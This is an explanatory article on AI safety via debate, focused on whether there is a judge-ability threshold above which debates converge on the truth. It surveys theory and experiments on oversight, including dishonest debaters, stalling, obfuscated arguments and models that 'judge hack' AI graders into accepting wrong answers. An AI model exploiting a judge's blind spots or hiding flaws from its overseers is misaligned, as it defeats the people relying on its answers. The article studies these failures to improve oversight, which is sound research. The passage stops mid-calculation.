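# Is there a level of judge ability above which AI debates converge on the truth, and are people above it?

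## What do the two questions about judges in AI debate ask?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which system won. Developers can then use the verdict to answer the question or as a reward signal in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

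Training by debate rewards honesty if the judge can tell a sound argument from an unsound one after seeing both, but it will produce clever falsehoods if those can sway the judge. "AI Safety via Debate", the paper that proposed the method, conjectures that there is a level of judging ability, the judge threshold, above which debate leads to the truth and below which it fails. The first question is whether this threshold exists. The second is whether people are above it when they judge alone, without special training, a panel or an AI assistant.

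### Why a weak judge would supervise a stronger AI

Much current AI training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the task of rewarding the right behaviour in such cases "scalable oversight".

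Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. For harder ones, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot has to do a backflip. They compare the first kind of task to P in complexity theory, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and the second to NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need criticism in turn. This sequence leads to debate, in which two systems attack each other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

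Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers acting as judges would need a very long time to check a whole contract against the client's intentions. But if another AI objects to a clause, they can check the objection by reading only a few lines.

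Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot rate a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end. The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because the score in Go follows from fixed rules, while a human judge's decision is affected by their beliefs and blind spots.

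### The debate game

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

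The judge also needs an instruction, for instance to favour whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". A single model can play both sides in training, which keeps the debaters evenly matched. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and just give its answer, because the debates have already shaped its answers. The rules don't force a debater to lie, but experimenters usually assign one side the wrong answer to see whether that side wins.

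The standard example is a debate about where the user should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who decided at this point would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time, so the judge would now favor Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins.

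The judge in this story might have felt sure after Bob's first statement and then sure of the opposite after Alice's objection. The debate therefore ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, because by abandoning Alaska she admits that Bali beat it.

The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and jet lag. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) draw the omitted material as a tree of possible debates. Along one branch, Alice says that Bali is far too hot, and Bob replies that the user prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but Bob points out that it is January, and Alice loses this debate too. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments win, she will have picked her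 best one, and its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. The judge can therefore rely on a single path instead of reading the whole tree, which no judge has time to do. OpenAI's announcement of the method described the same process as a dispute that narrows to simpler and simpler facts until the judge can settle one directly.

This argument depends on good debaters and on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that two debaters at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in only some settings.

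A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one. If Bob exposes Alice's lie with an argument the judge cannot follow, or follows but dislikes, Alice has no reason to stop lying. So the central claim can be true for one judge and false for another, even with the same debaters and the same question.

### Where the two questions come from

The threshold first appears in the 2018 paper, in a section on whether people simply believe what they want to hear. The worry is that Alice may open a debate with a falsehood the judge already believes. Psychologists call it "belief bias" when people rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. Bob's best reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and he has only one line of argument in which to convince the judge of them.

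Irving and colleagues answer with a theorem from complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with modest computing power can use debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class. From this they infer that there is "some threshold of judge performance" above which practically the only limit is the debaters' own capacity. They then ask whether humans are above that threshold.

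The theorem does not establish a threshold of judge ability. It shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but not what happens with a slightly worse judge or whether every better judge would also succeed, and a threshold depends on both. The judge in the theorem is also a program that makes no errors, a simplification the authors acknowledge at the end of the paper. They say that only experiments can tell whether people are good enough judges. They add that, for safety, a debate does little harm if it ends with the debaters honestly admitting that they cannot resolve the question, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous.

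Irving and Askell stated the conjecture more fully a year later, describing debate as an amplifier. Some judges are biased but willing to adjust once somebody exposes the bias, or can check facts but do not know where to look. Honest debaters can help these judges reach conclusions they would never have reached alone. Other judges gladly accept statements that reinforce their prejudices and resist contrary evidence. With these judges, a debater's best strategy may be to feed the prejudice, which would make the verdicts more biased than the judges were at the start. If this is right, debate works above some level of judge ability and fails below it.

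They call the threshold model "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. Even if the threshold exists, they find it unclear whether people are above it, since people can reason about almost anything but do so with limited ability and many biases.

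They also remark that training adapts the debaters to the judge the developers have chosen, which raises the standard that the judge has to meet. Unlike a random sample of people who like to argue, these debaters will learn either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A flaw in reasoning that seldom matters in ordinary conversation could then decide one debate after another.

Whether people are above the threshold is still an open question. Shah and colleagues credit Irving and Askell with the idea of a minimum capability and repeat that experiments are needed to find out whether people have it. UK AISI's list of open problems includes a version of the question, which is whether people can tell who is right when one copy of a strong model criticises another copy's argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,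 2026), the most recent large experiment with people, found that debate improved their verdicts, but only to 57.6% correct on questions with two possible answers. Each side had only three turns, so the result does not show how accurate people would be after longer debates.

### What a threshold would be

A little notation makes the conjecture precise. Take a class of questions that have correct answers. Let s stand for judge strength, meaning how reliably the judge tells sound arguments from unsound ones once the debaters have put them forward. Let n be the debate length, counted as the number of statements before the verdict. Write a(s, n) for the share of the questions on which the judge reaches the correct verdict under optimal play, where each debater argues in the way that gives it the best chance of winning with this judge against the best opponent. A judge threshold s* exists for that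 class if

a(s, n) → 1 as n → ∞ for every s above s*, and for no s below s*.

This follows Kovařík and Carey (2019). Their paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, presents an early mathematical model of debate and defines a debate design's error as how far the winning answer is from the truth under optimal play. Where answers are either right or wrong, the average error is 1 − a(s, n). The paper also defines a stricter, worst-case measure, which requires the debate to come out right in every possible state of the world. The average can be good even when this requirement isn't met, because a(s, n) can tend to 1 even if, at every length, a few rare questions still come out wrong.

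Majority voting has an exact threshold for voter ability. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention when they discuss panels of judges, concerns voters who decide independently and are each right with the same probability. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if that probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below. If the probability is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If it is 0.4, the figures are about 25% and 2%. The theorem does not apply to debate because the steps of a debate are not independent. The debaters choose each statement with the judge's weak spots in mind, and a judge may repeat the same mistake whenever a certain kind of argument comes up.

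The definition also implies less about weak judges than the amplifier idea does. Below s*, it requires only that the share of correct verdicts not approach 100%. That share might level off at 90%, which would be useful for many purposes, or fall towards zero. Irving and Askell fear that weak judges do worse with debate than without it.

Four pictures are compatible with what anyone knew when the conjecture appeared:

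| Picture | What happens to a(s, n) as debates get longer | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | It rises to 1 just above s* and collapses just below | A small improvement in judging could turn failure into success |
| Wide intermediate region | Over a broad range of s it levels off somewhere short of 1 | People could benefit from debate and still never become reliable judges |
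| A different threshold for each kind of question | At the same s, it rises to 1 for some kinds and not for others | People could be good enough for arithmetic and too weak for ethics |
| No threshold | No s is enough, or some stronger judges fail where weaker ones succeed | Finding better judges would not be a dependable remedy |

If the intermediate region is wide, s* may still exist in the formal sense, at the region's upper edge, but there is no tipping point. Debate would begin to help at one level of judge ability and become trustworthy only at a much higher one, so evidence that debate helps people would be only weak evidence that they have reached s*.

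Another difficulty is that the threshold can vary by question. Suppose that half of a set of questions needs a judge with a strength of 0.6 on some scale and the other half needs 0.9. Debates with a judge at 0.8 will converge on the truth only for the first half. The threshold for the whole set is 0.9, the highest that any question in it requires. A single overall figure for mixed questions can hide this variation. Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem when they remarked that one can believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

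Some debates have no such threshold, because no skill in weighing arguments can help the judge. Suppose the two debaters see a coin toss and the judge does not. One says heads, the other says tails, and the judge has nothing to check. Irving and Askell use this example to explain why any useful debate needs some facts that the judge can check.

Since the definition lets n grow without limit, it also doesn't account for the judge's limited patience. In a toy model by Kovařík and Carey, the world consists of many separate features, each debater can reveal N of them, and the judge reasons correctly from whatever they reveal. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate gets it right, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. So a judge may be strong enough in principle and still fail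 in every debate short enough for a person to sit through.

### A settled verdict and a correct one

"Convergence" can also mean that the judge's opinion stops changing. Irving and colleagues use the word this way when they say that, by the final statement, further argument should no longer persuade the judge. A settled verdict can still be wrong, for example if the judge believed the falsehood at the start and never moved. Kovařík and Carey allow for debates so biased that no number of honest arguments would convince the judge. They also describe stalling, in which a dishonest debater keeps raising plausible problems that take time to answer, until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression.

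A judge's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In another of their examples, the question is whether a list of hidden digits contains an odd number of ones. Every digit is a one, but the judge expects ones to be rare. Each time a debater reveals another one, the judge changes sides and is nearly certain that no more are coming, so whoever speaks last wins.

The two kinds of convergence also differ in what an experimenter can observe. An experimenter can ask a judge for an opinion after each statement and see whether it has settled, even on a question nobody can answer. To learn whether the verdict is correct, the experimenter must already know the answer. Irving and Askell point out that researchers therefore have to measure judges on problems that have another source of truth, although debate is meant for problems that don't.

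### Why judge strength may not be a single number

The definition puts s on a single scale, but there are reasons to doubt that such a scale exists. Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to judge a debate from knowledge of its subject, and ask whether that ability carries over from one field to another. Expertise often doesn't carry over. If judging ability doesn't either, a person has several values of s, and testing them in one field provides little evidence of how well they would judge in another.

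Even within one field, a judge's error rate depends on who picks the questions. Irving returned to this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute. He considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, which could mean either the questions people ordinarily meet or the ones trained debaters steer towards. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions. If the debaters learn to bring every dispute down to something within that 1%, the same judge is wrong every time. The judge's error rate on a standard test would then be accurate but useless for predicting the outcome of debates.

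It is also unclear whether a judge's strength depends on the judge alone or on the gap in ability between the judge and the AI. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a simpler case with no opponent, in which small language models were trained one at a time on school mathematics problems, with another AI model as the judge and no answer key. Judge hacking, in which a system wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right, was common: judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy hardly improved. On a scale where 0 means no more gullible than at the start and 1 means accepting every wrong answer, three judges of similar size (7 to 8 billion parameters) ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, but with only 12 pairings of judge and model, Wang could not rule out that the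 gap in ability between judge and model was the real cause.

If the gap does count, people could be good enough judges for one generation of AI and too weak for the next. The definition of a(s, n) avoids this by assuming optimal play, so the judge already faces the best possible debaters. As a result, no experiment measures a(s, n) directly. Experiments measure how well a judge does against the debaters available at the time, and better debaters could change the result in either direction, since both the liar and the honest side would improve.

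### How experiments create a weak judge

In 2018 there were few tasks on which AI was better than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed to replace a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". In this setup, called information asymmetry, the debaters see a text or an image that the judge cannot see. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing single pixels. With six random pixels the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with six pixels chosen in debate it picked the honest side on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The four-pixel judge was weaker and gained more from debate, but its debates were also shorter and it was trained separately, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of judge strength.

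Hiding information from the judge is an imperfect way to simulate a more capable AI. Shah and colleagues observe that it leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas future systems may also reason better than people and be more persuasive. Some of the benefit of debate may come from revealing the hidden text to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Researchers can instead hide nothing and pair strong debaters with a less capable judge. Carro and colleagues did this by having non-experts judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on specialised scientific topics. Weaker AI models can also serve as judges, but Shah and colleagues warn that they may be too poor at following arguments for us to learn much about people from them.

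Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. In Carro and colleagues' version, the consultant argued for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Consultancy imitates ordinary human feedback, where a rater sees a model's case for its own output and hears no reply. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater has helped them. Many studies add a second comparison, in which the judge answers without hearing any arguments, to find out how much the judge already knew.

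## What has been proved for a judge who makes no mistakes?

A proof can assume ideal debaters and judges, while an experiment has to use the ones available. The strongest theoretical results about debate assume a judge who never makes mistakes. They come from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

### From checking an answer to judging a debate

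Let m be the length of a question in bits. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of m, such as m² or m³. For a question of 100 bits, m³ is a million, while 2^m is about 10^30, which is more steps than any computer could carry out. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) uses Sudoku as an example, because filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

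PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory is reusable, so a program with little of it can still run for an exponential number of steps. PSPACE contains everything in P and NP, as well as the problem of deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though most complexity theorists expect it differs from both. If P and PSPACE were the same, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all these questions alone, and debate would add nothing in this model.

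Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and returns yes or no. They then ask which problems H can settle as the debaters make more statements about a question q:

| Who speaks before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) returns yes | P | Supervised learning |
| Alice offers x | there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes | NP | Reinforcement learning with one system |
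| Alice offers x, Bob replies y | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) returns yes | Σ₂P | Games of two rounds |
| Both, for a fixed number k of statements | the same pattern holds with k alternating choices | ΣₖP | Games of k rounds |
| Both, for a number of statements that grows polynomially with m | the same pattern holds with that many choices | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

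An opponent can help the judge even in a debate with one claim and one reply. Suppose a judge can compare any two holiday destinations but has no time to survey them all. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best destination, so the judge ends up with the best one without surveying the rest.

### The PSPACE theorem

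The theorem of Irving and colleagues covers the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer, and the number of statements in the debate is polynomial in m.

The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a formula of the kind in the table, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Alice makes the "there is" choices, Bob makes the "for every" choices, and the judge evaluates the formula with those choices filled in. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

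The textbook result relies on repeatedly halving a long calculation. Suppose a program uses M bits of memory. The memory can be in at most 2^M different states, so a program that stops at all must stop within 2^M steps. Alice claims that the program stops with the answer "yes", and she states what the memory contains halfway through the run. If her claim is false, then either the first half of the run does not lead to that midpoint or the second half does not lead from there to "yes". Bob picks the faulty half, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until a single step is left for the judge to check. This takes only about M rounds, even though the run may take as many as 2^M steps.

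Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can work out the winner with polynomial memory by trying the possible debates one after another. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied much the same question under a different name in 1981, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) acknowledges.

### A dispute about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting the primes below some large number. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They keep halving the range this way until one number is left.

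| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her parts must add up to seven, so at least one half would still have a false count. If she says six and divides it correctly, Bob cannot steer the debate to any number where she is wrong.

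Doubling the range adds only one row to the table. A dispute about the primes below 2^100, a number with 31 digits, takes 100 rows. The judge does 100 additions and tests one number, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^50 steps, or about a million billion.

The judge never counts the primes, though. If Alice had truthfully said six and Bob had steered the debate to 13, the judge would have confirmed only that 13 is prime, which is compatible with many totals. The verdict is right because Bob would have chosen another path if Alice had lied. The judge has to rely on this without seeing it.

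### What the theorem implies about a threshold

The theorem covers only a judge who never errs, so it does not establish the threshold that Irving and colleagues inferred from it. For such a judge, the share of correct verdicts, a(s, n), reaches 100% at a finite debate length that depends on the size of the questions.

The judge in the theorem also has rules designed for the specific problem. In the prime debate, the judge requires Alice to divide her counts into parts, rejects parts that do not add up to the count she divided, and decides the debate by the last number. A different problem needs a different program H. A person who judges all kinds of questions would need to know, or work out, which rules suit each one.

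The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. To choose the right half in the prime debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, so he has to solve the problem himself. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that finding a faulty sub-claim can take far more computation than producing it. With real debaters, this leads to obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the faulty step.

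Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems with suitable incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. The theorem assumes optimal play instead of truthfulness. Whichever debater has the right answer can win, so an optimal player chooses the right answer. Whether training produces anything close to optimal play is an empirical question.

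### A judge who distrusts the debaters

Suppose a person judges the prime debate by forming an honest opinion of who is right. Alice has truthfully said there are six primes, Bob has disputed it, and the debate has narrowed to the number 13. The judge has checked one number out of sixteen and heard claims from two systems that may both be lying. This should hardly change the judge's opinion about the total, and with 2^100 numbers in the range, it should make practically no difference.

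Alice then has no reason to divide her count. Each part gives Bob something new to attack without making her total more believable to this judge. She does better by repeating her answer and sounding trustworthy. The protocol fails even though the judge has made no mistake about any number.

A judge who believes that training has already made Alice honest has the opposite problem. This judge sees Bob's objections as probable lies, and may see even a proven error as a slip that leaves Alice's total intact. Alice can then lie without being punished, and the judge's trust is no longer justified.

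The program H avoids both problems because it applies a rule that doesn't depend on any opinion about the answer. It treats every claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged as true and decides the debate by the last disputed claim. This is reasonable if the debaters are good, since Bob would have challenged a false claim if he could win by doing so. The argument can be extended step by step from short debates to longer ones. If short debates reliably expose lies, the judge of a slightly longer debate can accept an unchallenged claim, because the opponent could have started a short debate about it. But Bob will miss many false claims early in training, so his silence is weak evidence then, and even later it is only as reliable as his ability to find errors.

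Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. Under their rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one. They thought people might need explicit instruction to judge such debates properly.

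So a person could be excellent at telling sound arguments from unsound ones and still reward the wrong behavior by weighing the whole exchange, as a sensible listener would. Judge strength, as defined earlier, does not measure whether the judge follows the rule. A fair test of unaided people would have to explain the rule first, because it is part of the game.

### When the debaters have limited time

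In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computation. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a little more time than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited time. The judge asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the task is.

The proofs treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that anyone can ask it questions but nobody can inspect how it reaches its answers. This is one reason to use two debaters. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but his method needs the exact code of the calculation, and there is no code for human judgment. His result no longer holds when calculations may consult a black box, but the debate theorem does.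 However, Chen and colleagues proved that one system is enough if changing a small fraction of the human answers never changes the result, because the checker can then test a sample of them.

The simplest protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses cross-examination, which lets participants question separate copies of a debater and lets the judge skip most of the transcript. Alice writes out the entire calculation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can solve without a better judge from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that researchers believe is much larger.

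People do not always agree, so another protocol treats each human answer as partly random. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. As long as small changes in the raters' answers cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion, the right side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had the proof checked by computer.

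A fixed number of human answers can still be very large. Even in a favorable case, the constants in the published protocol require millions of ratings of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

The raters in this model also cannot be wrong, because the correct answer is defined as the result of the calculation using their judgments. If most people misjudge a certain kind of study, the protocol reproduces the misjudgment.

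Because of the limit on computation, the protocols cover fewer problems. The honest debater must be able to write out an argument that a person with enough patience could have checked in full. An argument that goes through every number below 2^100 does not qualify. When a qualifying argument exists, the judge has to be right about whichever step Bob picks, but does not have to understand the whole argument. The debaters have to predict accurately what people would say about every step.

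### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to reach the correct verdict every time.

Any calculation on a fixed number of bits can take the form of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If the final result is wrong, at least one gate has an output that does not follow from its inputs, and Bob writes down the number of one such gate. The judge reads that number, Alice's output for the gate and the values of its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, a gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

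The debaters can do the same with the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation H would have made to reach its verdict, and Bob points to one gate. So for any problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log m. (The exact result is for PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a fixed set of notes for each question length.) The judge cannot do much better if the answer depends on all m bits of the question. A verdict reached by reading r bits can depend on at most 2^r places, so r must be at least log₂ m.

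For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20. That is close to the minimum, though their theorem allows a multiple of it. If H needs a circuit of m² gates to judge the original debate, the formula gives 43 bits, and for m³ gates it gives 63, both still tiny compared with the length of the question.

Reasoning power hardly matters for a judge who makes no errors. Someone who can check one logic gate can judge a debate as well as any polynomial-time program, and people can check a logic gate. If people fall short, it will be because they are unreliable or do not follow the rules, rather than because they cannot compute enough. The judge reads only a few bits, so misreading one can reverse the verdict.

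These savings depend on Bob being able to find the faulty gate. Li and colleagues studied what happens when he can't. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and she says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one at random from those she listed as supportive, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. But if she says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Their protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

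A complicated argument has several levels, because each paper's reliability rests on further claims. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, five levels down there are about 9.5 billion. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, a single debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates, each of which may need one human judgment, are enough to expose it with 99% probability. Li and colleagues proved that, while human judgment stays a black box, no other protocol can reduce the number of human judgments by more than a constant factor. So even with a perfect judge, the number of judgments needed depends heavily on how well the debaters find each other's errors.

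### How long is long enough?

Kovařík and Carey work out exactly how long a debate needs to be in a much simpler setting, called feature debates, where each debater can only reveal N separate features of the world. They show that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N features, but that the debate may fail badly if it depends on N + 1.

Suppose there are many dials, each showing a number between 0 and 1. The question is whether three particular dials all read exactly 1, and they do. If each debater can reveal three dials, the honest debater reveals those three and wins. If each can reveal only two, the honest debater reveals two of the three and the opponent reveals irrelevant dials. The judge thinks every reading is equally likely, so the chance that the third dial reads exactly 1 is zero. The judge therefore concludes that the answer is certainly no, and the error is 1,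 the largest possible. This worst case is very unlikely, since the judge gave it a probability of zero from the start.

The average error can be large too. Suppose the question is whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads. With three rounds, either debater can reveal all the coins. With two, a debater who wants to keep the judge from learning the answer can reveal irrelevant features, and at least one coin stays hidden. The hidden coin is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even, so the judge stays at 50%. Both debaters' best answer is then "one half", which is off by 0.5 however the coins fell.

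The failure in the dial debate is more dangerous than the one in the coin debate, because the judge is certain of a wrong answer. In the coin debate, the winning answer amounts to an admission that nobody can settle the question in a debate of this length.

The length of a debate also depends on what claims the debaters may make. To settle whether a million coins show an odd number of heads, a feature debate needs a million rounds. If Alice may make claims about groups of coins, she can say whether each half contains an odd number of heads, and Bob can pick the half where she is lying. After 20 halvings, one coin is left to check. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to save a great deal of time. But the shorter debate works only if the judge accepts the claims that Bob doesn't challenge. A judge who counts only verified facts may need all million rounds.

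For some questions, the error shrinks gradually, and the debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If L is the most that the answer can vary overall, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. That is L/16 after 16 rounds and L/1,024 after 100.

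Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the order of the speakers to detect a debate that is too short or otherwise unreliable. If this changes the debaters' rewards substantially, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The check would catch the problem in their example of the hidden digits, where whoever speaks last wins, but not in the dial debate, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order.

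## Does a threshold survive when the judge makes mistakes?

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, but people do, and one wrong ruling late in a debate can undo all the sound reasoning before it. How much damage the ruling does depends on the structure of the argument and on whether the debaters can predict the mistake.

In Irving and Askell's tree of possible debates, each path leads to an end point, a claim small enough for the judge to rule on directly. Suppose the judge rules wrongly at some end points, scattered at random, and both debaters know which ones. Each debater will then steer towards an end point where the judge will rule in its favour, whether or not the ruling is right. The two calculations below work out the effect for trees with two options at every move. They are illustrations, and real debates may not have either tree's shape.

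### When every line of argument favours the honest side

Suppose Alice is honest and a perfect judge would side with her at every end point. The actual judge sides with her at each end point with probability p, independently of the others. Alice moves first and Bob moves last.

On the last move, Bob chooses between two end points and needs only one wrong ruling. Alice wins only if both rulings are right, which has probability p². One move earlier, Alice chooses between two positions of this kind, and she loses only if both are lost, which has probability (1 − p²)². Two moves therefore turn p into

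1 − (1 − p²)²

and each further pair of moves applies the formula again to the result. If the judge is right at 70% of the end points, Alice's chance of winning is 74% after two moves, 80% after four and 86% after six, and it tends to 100%. If the judge is right at 60%, her chance falls to 59%, then 58%, and tends to zero. The dividing line is the value of p that the formula leaves unchanged, (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In this model the judge threshold exists, and it is sharp.

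A judge who is right at 60% of the end points still fails here because Bob has the last move. If Alice moves last, the threshold drops to 0.382, and even a judge who is right at only 40% of the end points will find for her in a long enough debate. The designers can't choose to give the honest debater the last move, since they don't know which debater is honest. If they toss a coin for it, long debates end correctly when the judge's accuracy is above 0.618 and wrongly when it is below 0.382. In between, whoever moves last wins, honest or not, so half the verdicts are correct.

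*A min-max random game on a graph that is not a tree* (2024) credits the figure of 0.382 to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who derived it in 1980 for games whose end points have random winners. The dividing line moves when the players have more options, as Nau showed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982). Applied to the debate, his values give these thresholds for p:

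| Options per move | Threshold if the dishonest side moves last | Threshold if the honest side moves last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.056 |

With fifty statements to choose from, the last speaker needs a favourable ruling on only one, so the judge has to be right about 94% of the time to be safe in either speaking order. Debaters can choose from far more than fifty statements, but many of those would be paraphrases on which the judge makes the same mistake. The number of independent chances at a favourable ruling is therefore smaller than the number of statements, and nobody knows by how much.

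### When only one line is sound

Now suppose Alice has only two options at each turn, one sound and the other a false claim. If she makes the false claim, only one of Bob's two possible replies exposes it.

When the judge makes mistakes, we need two probabilities instead of one to describe a position. Let x be Alice's chance of winning from a position she would win before a perfect judge, and y her chance from one she would lose. If the judge errs at 10% of the end points, x starts at 0.9 and y at 0.1.

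If Alice has argued soundly, she should win from both positions Bob can move to, so she survives his move with probability x². If she has made a false claim, she should win from one and lose from the other, so she survives with probability xy.

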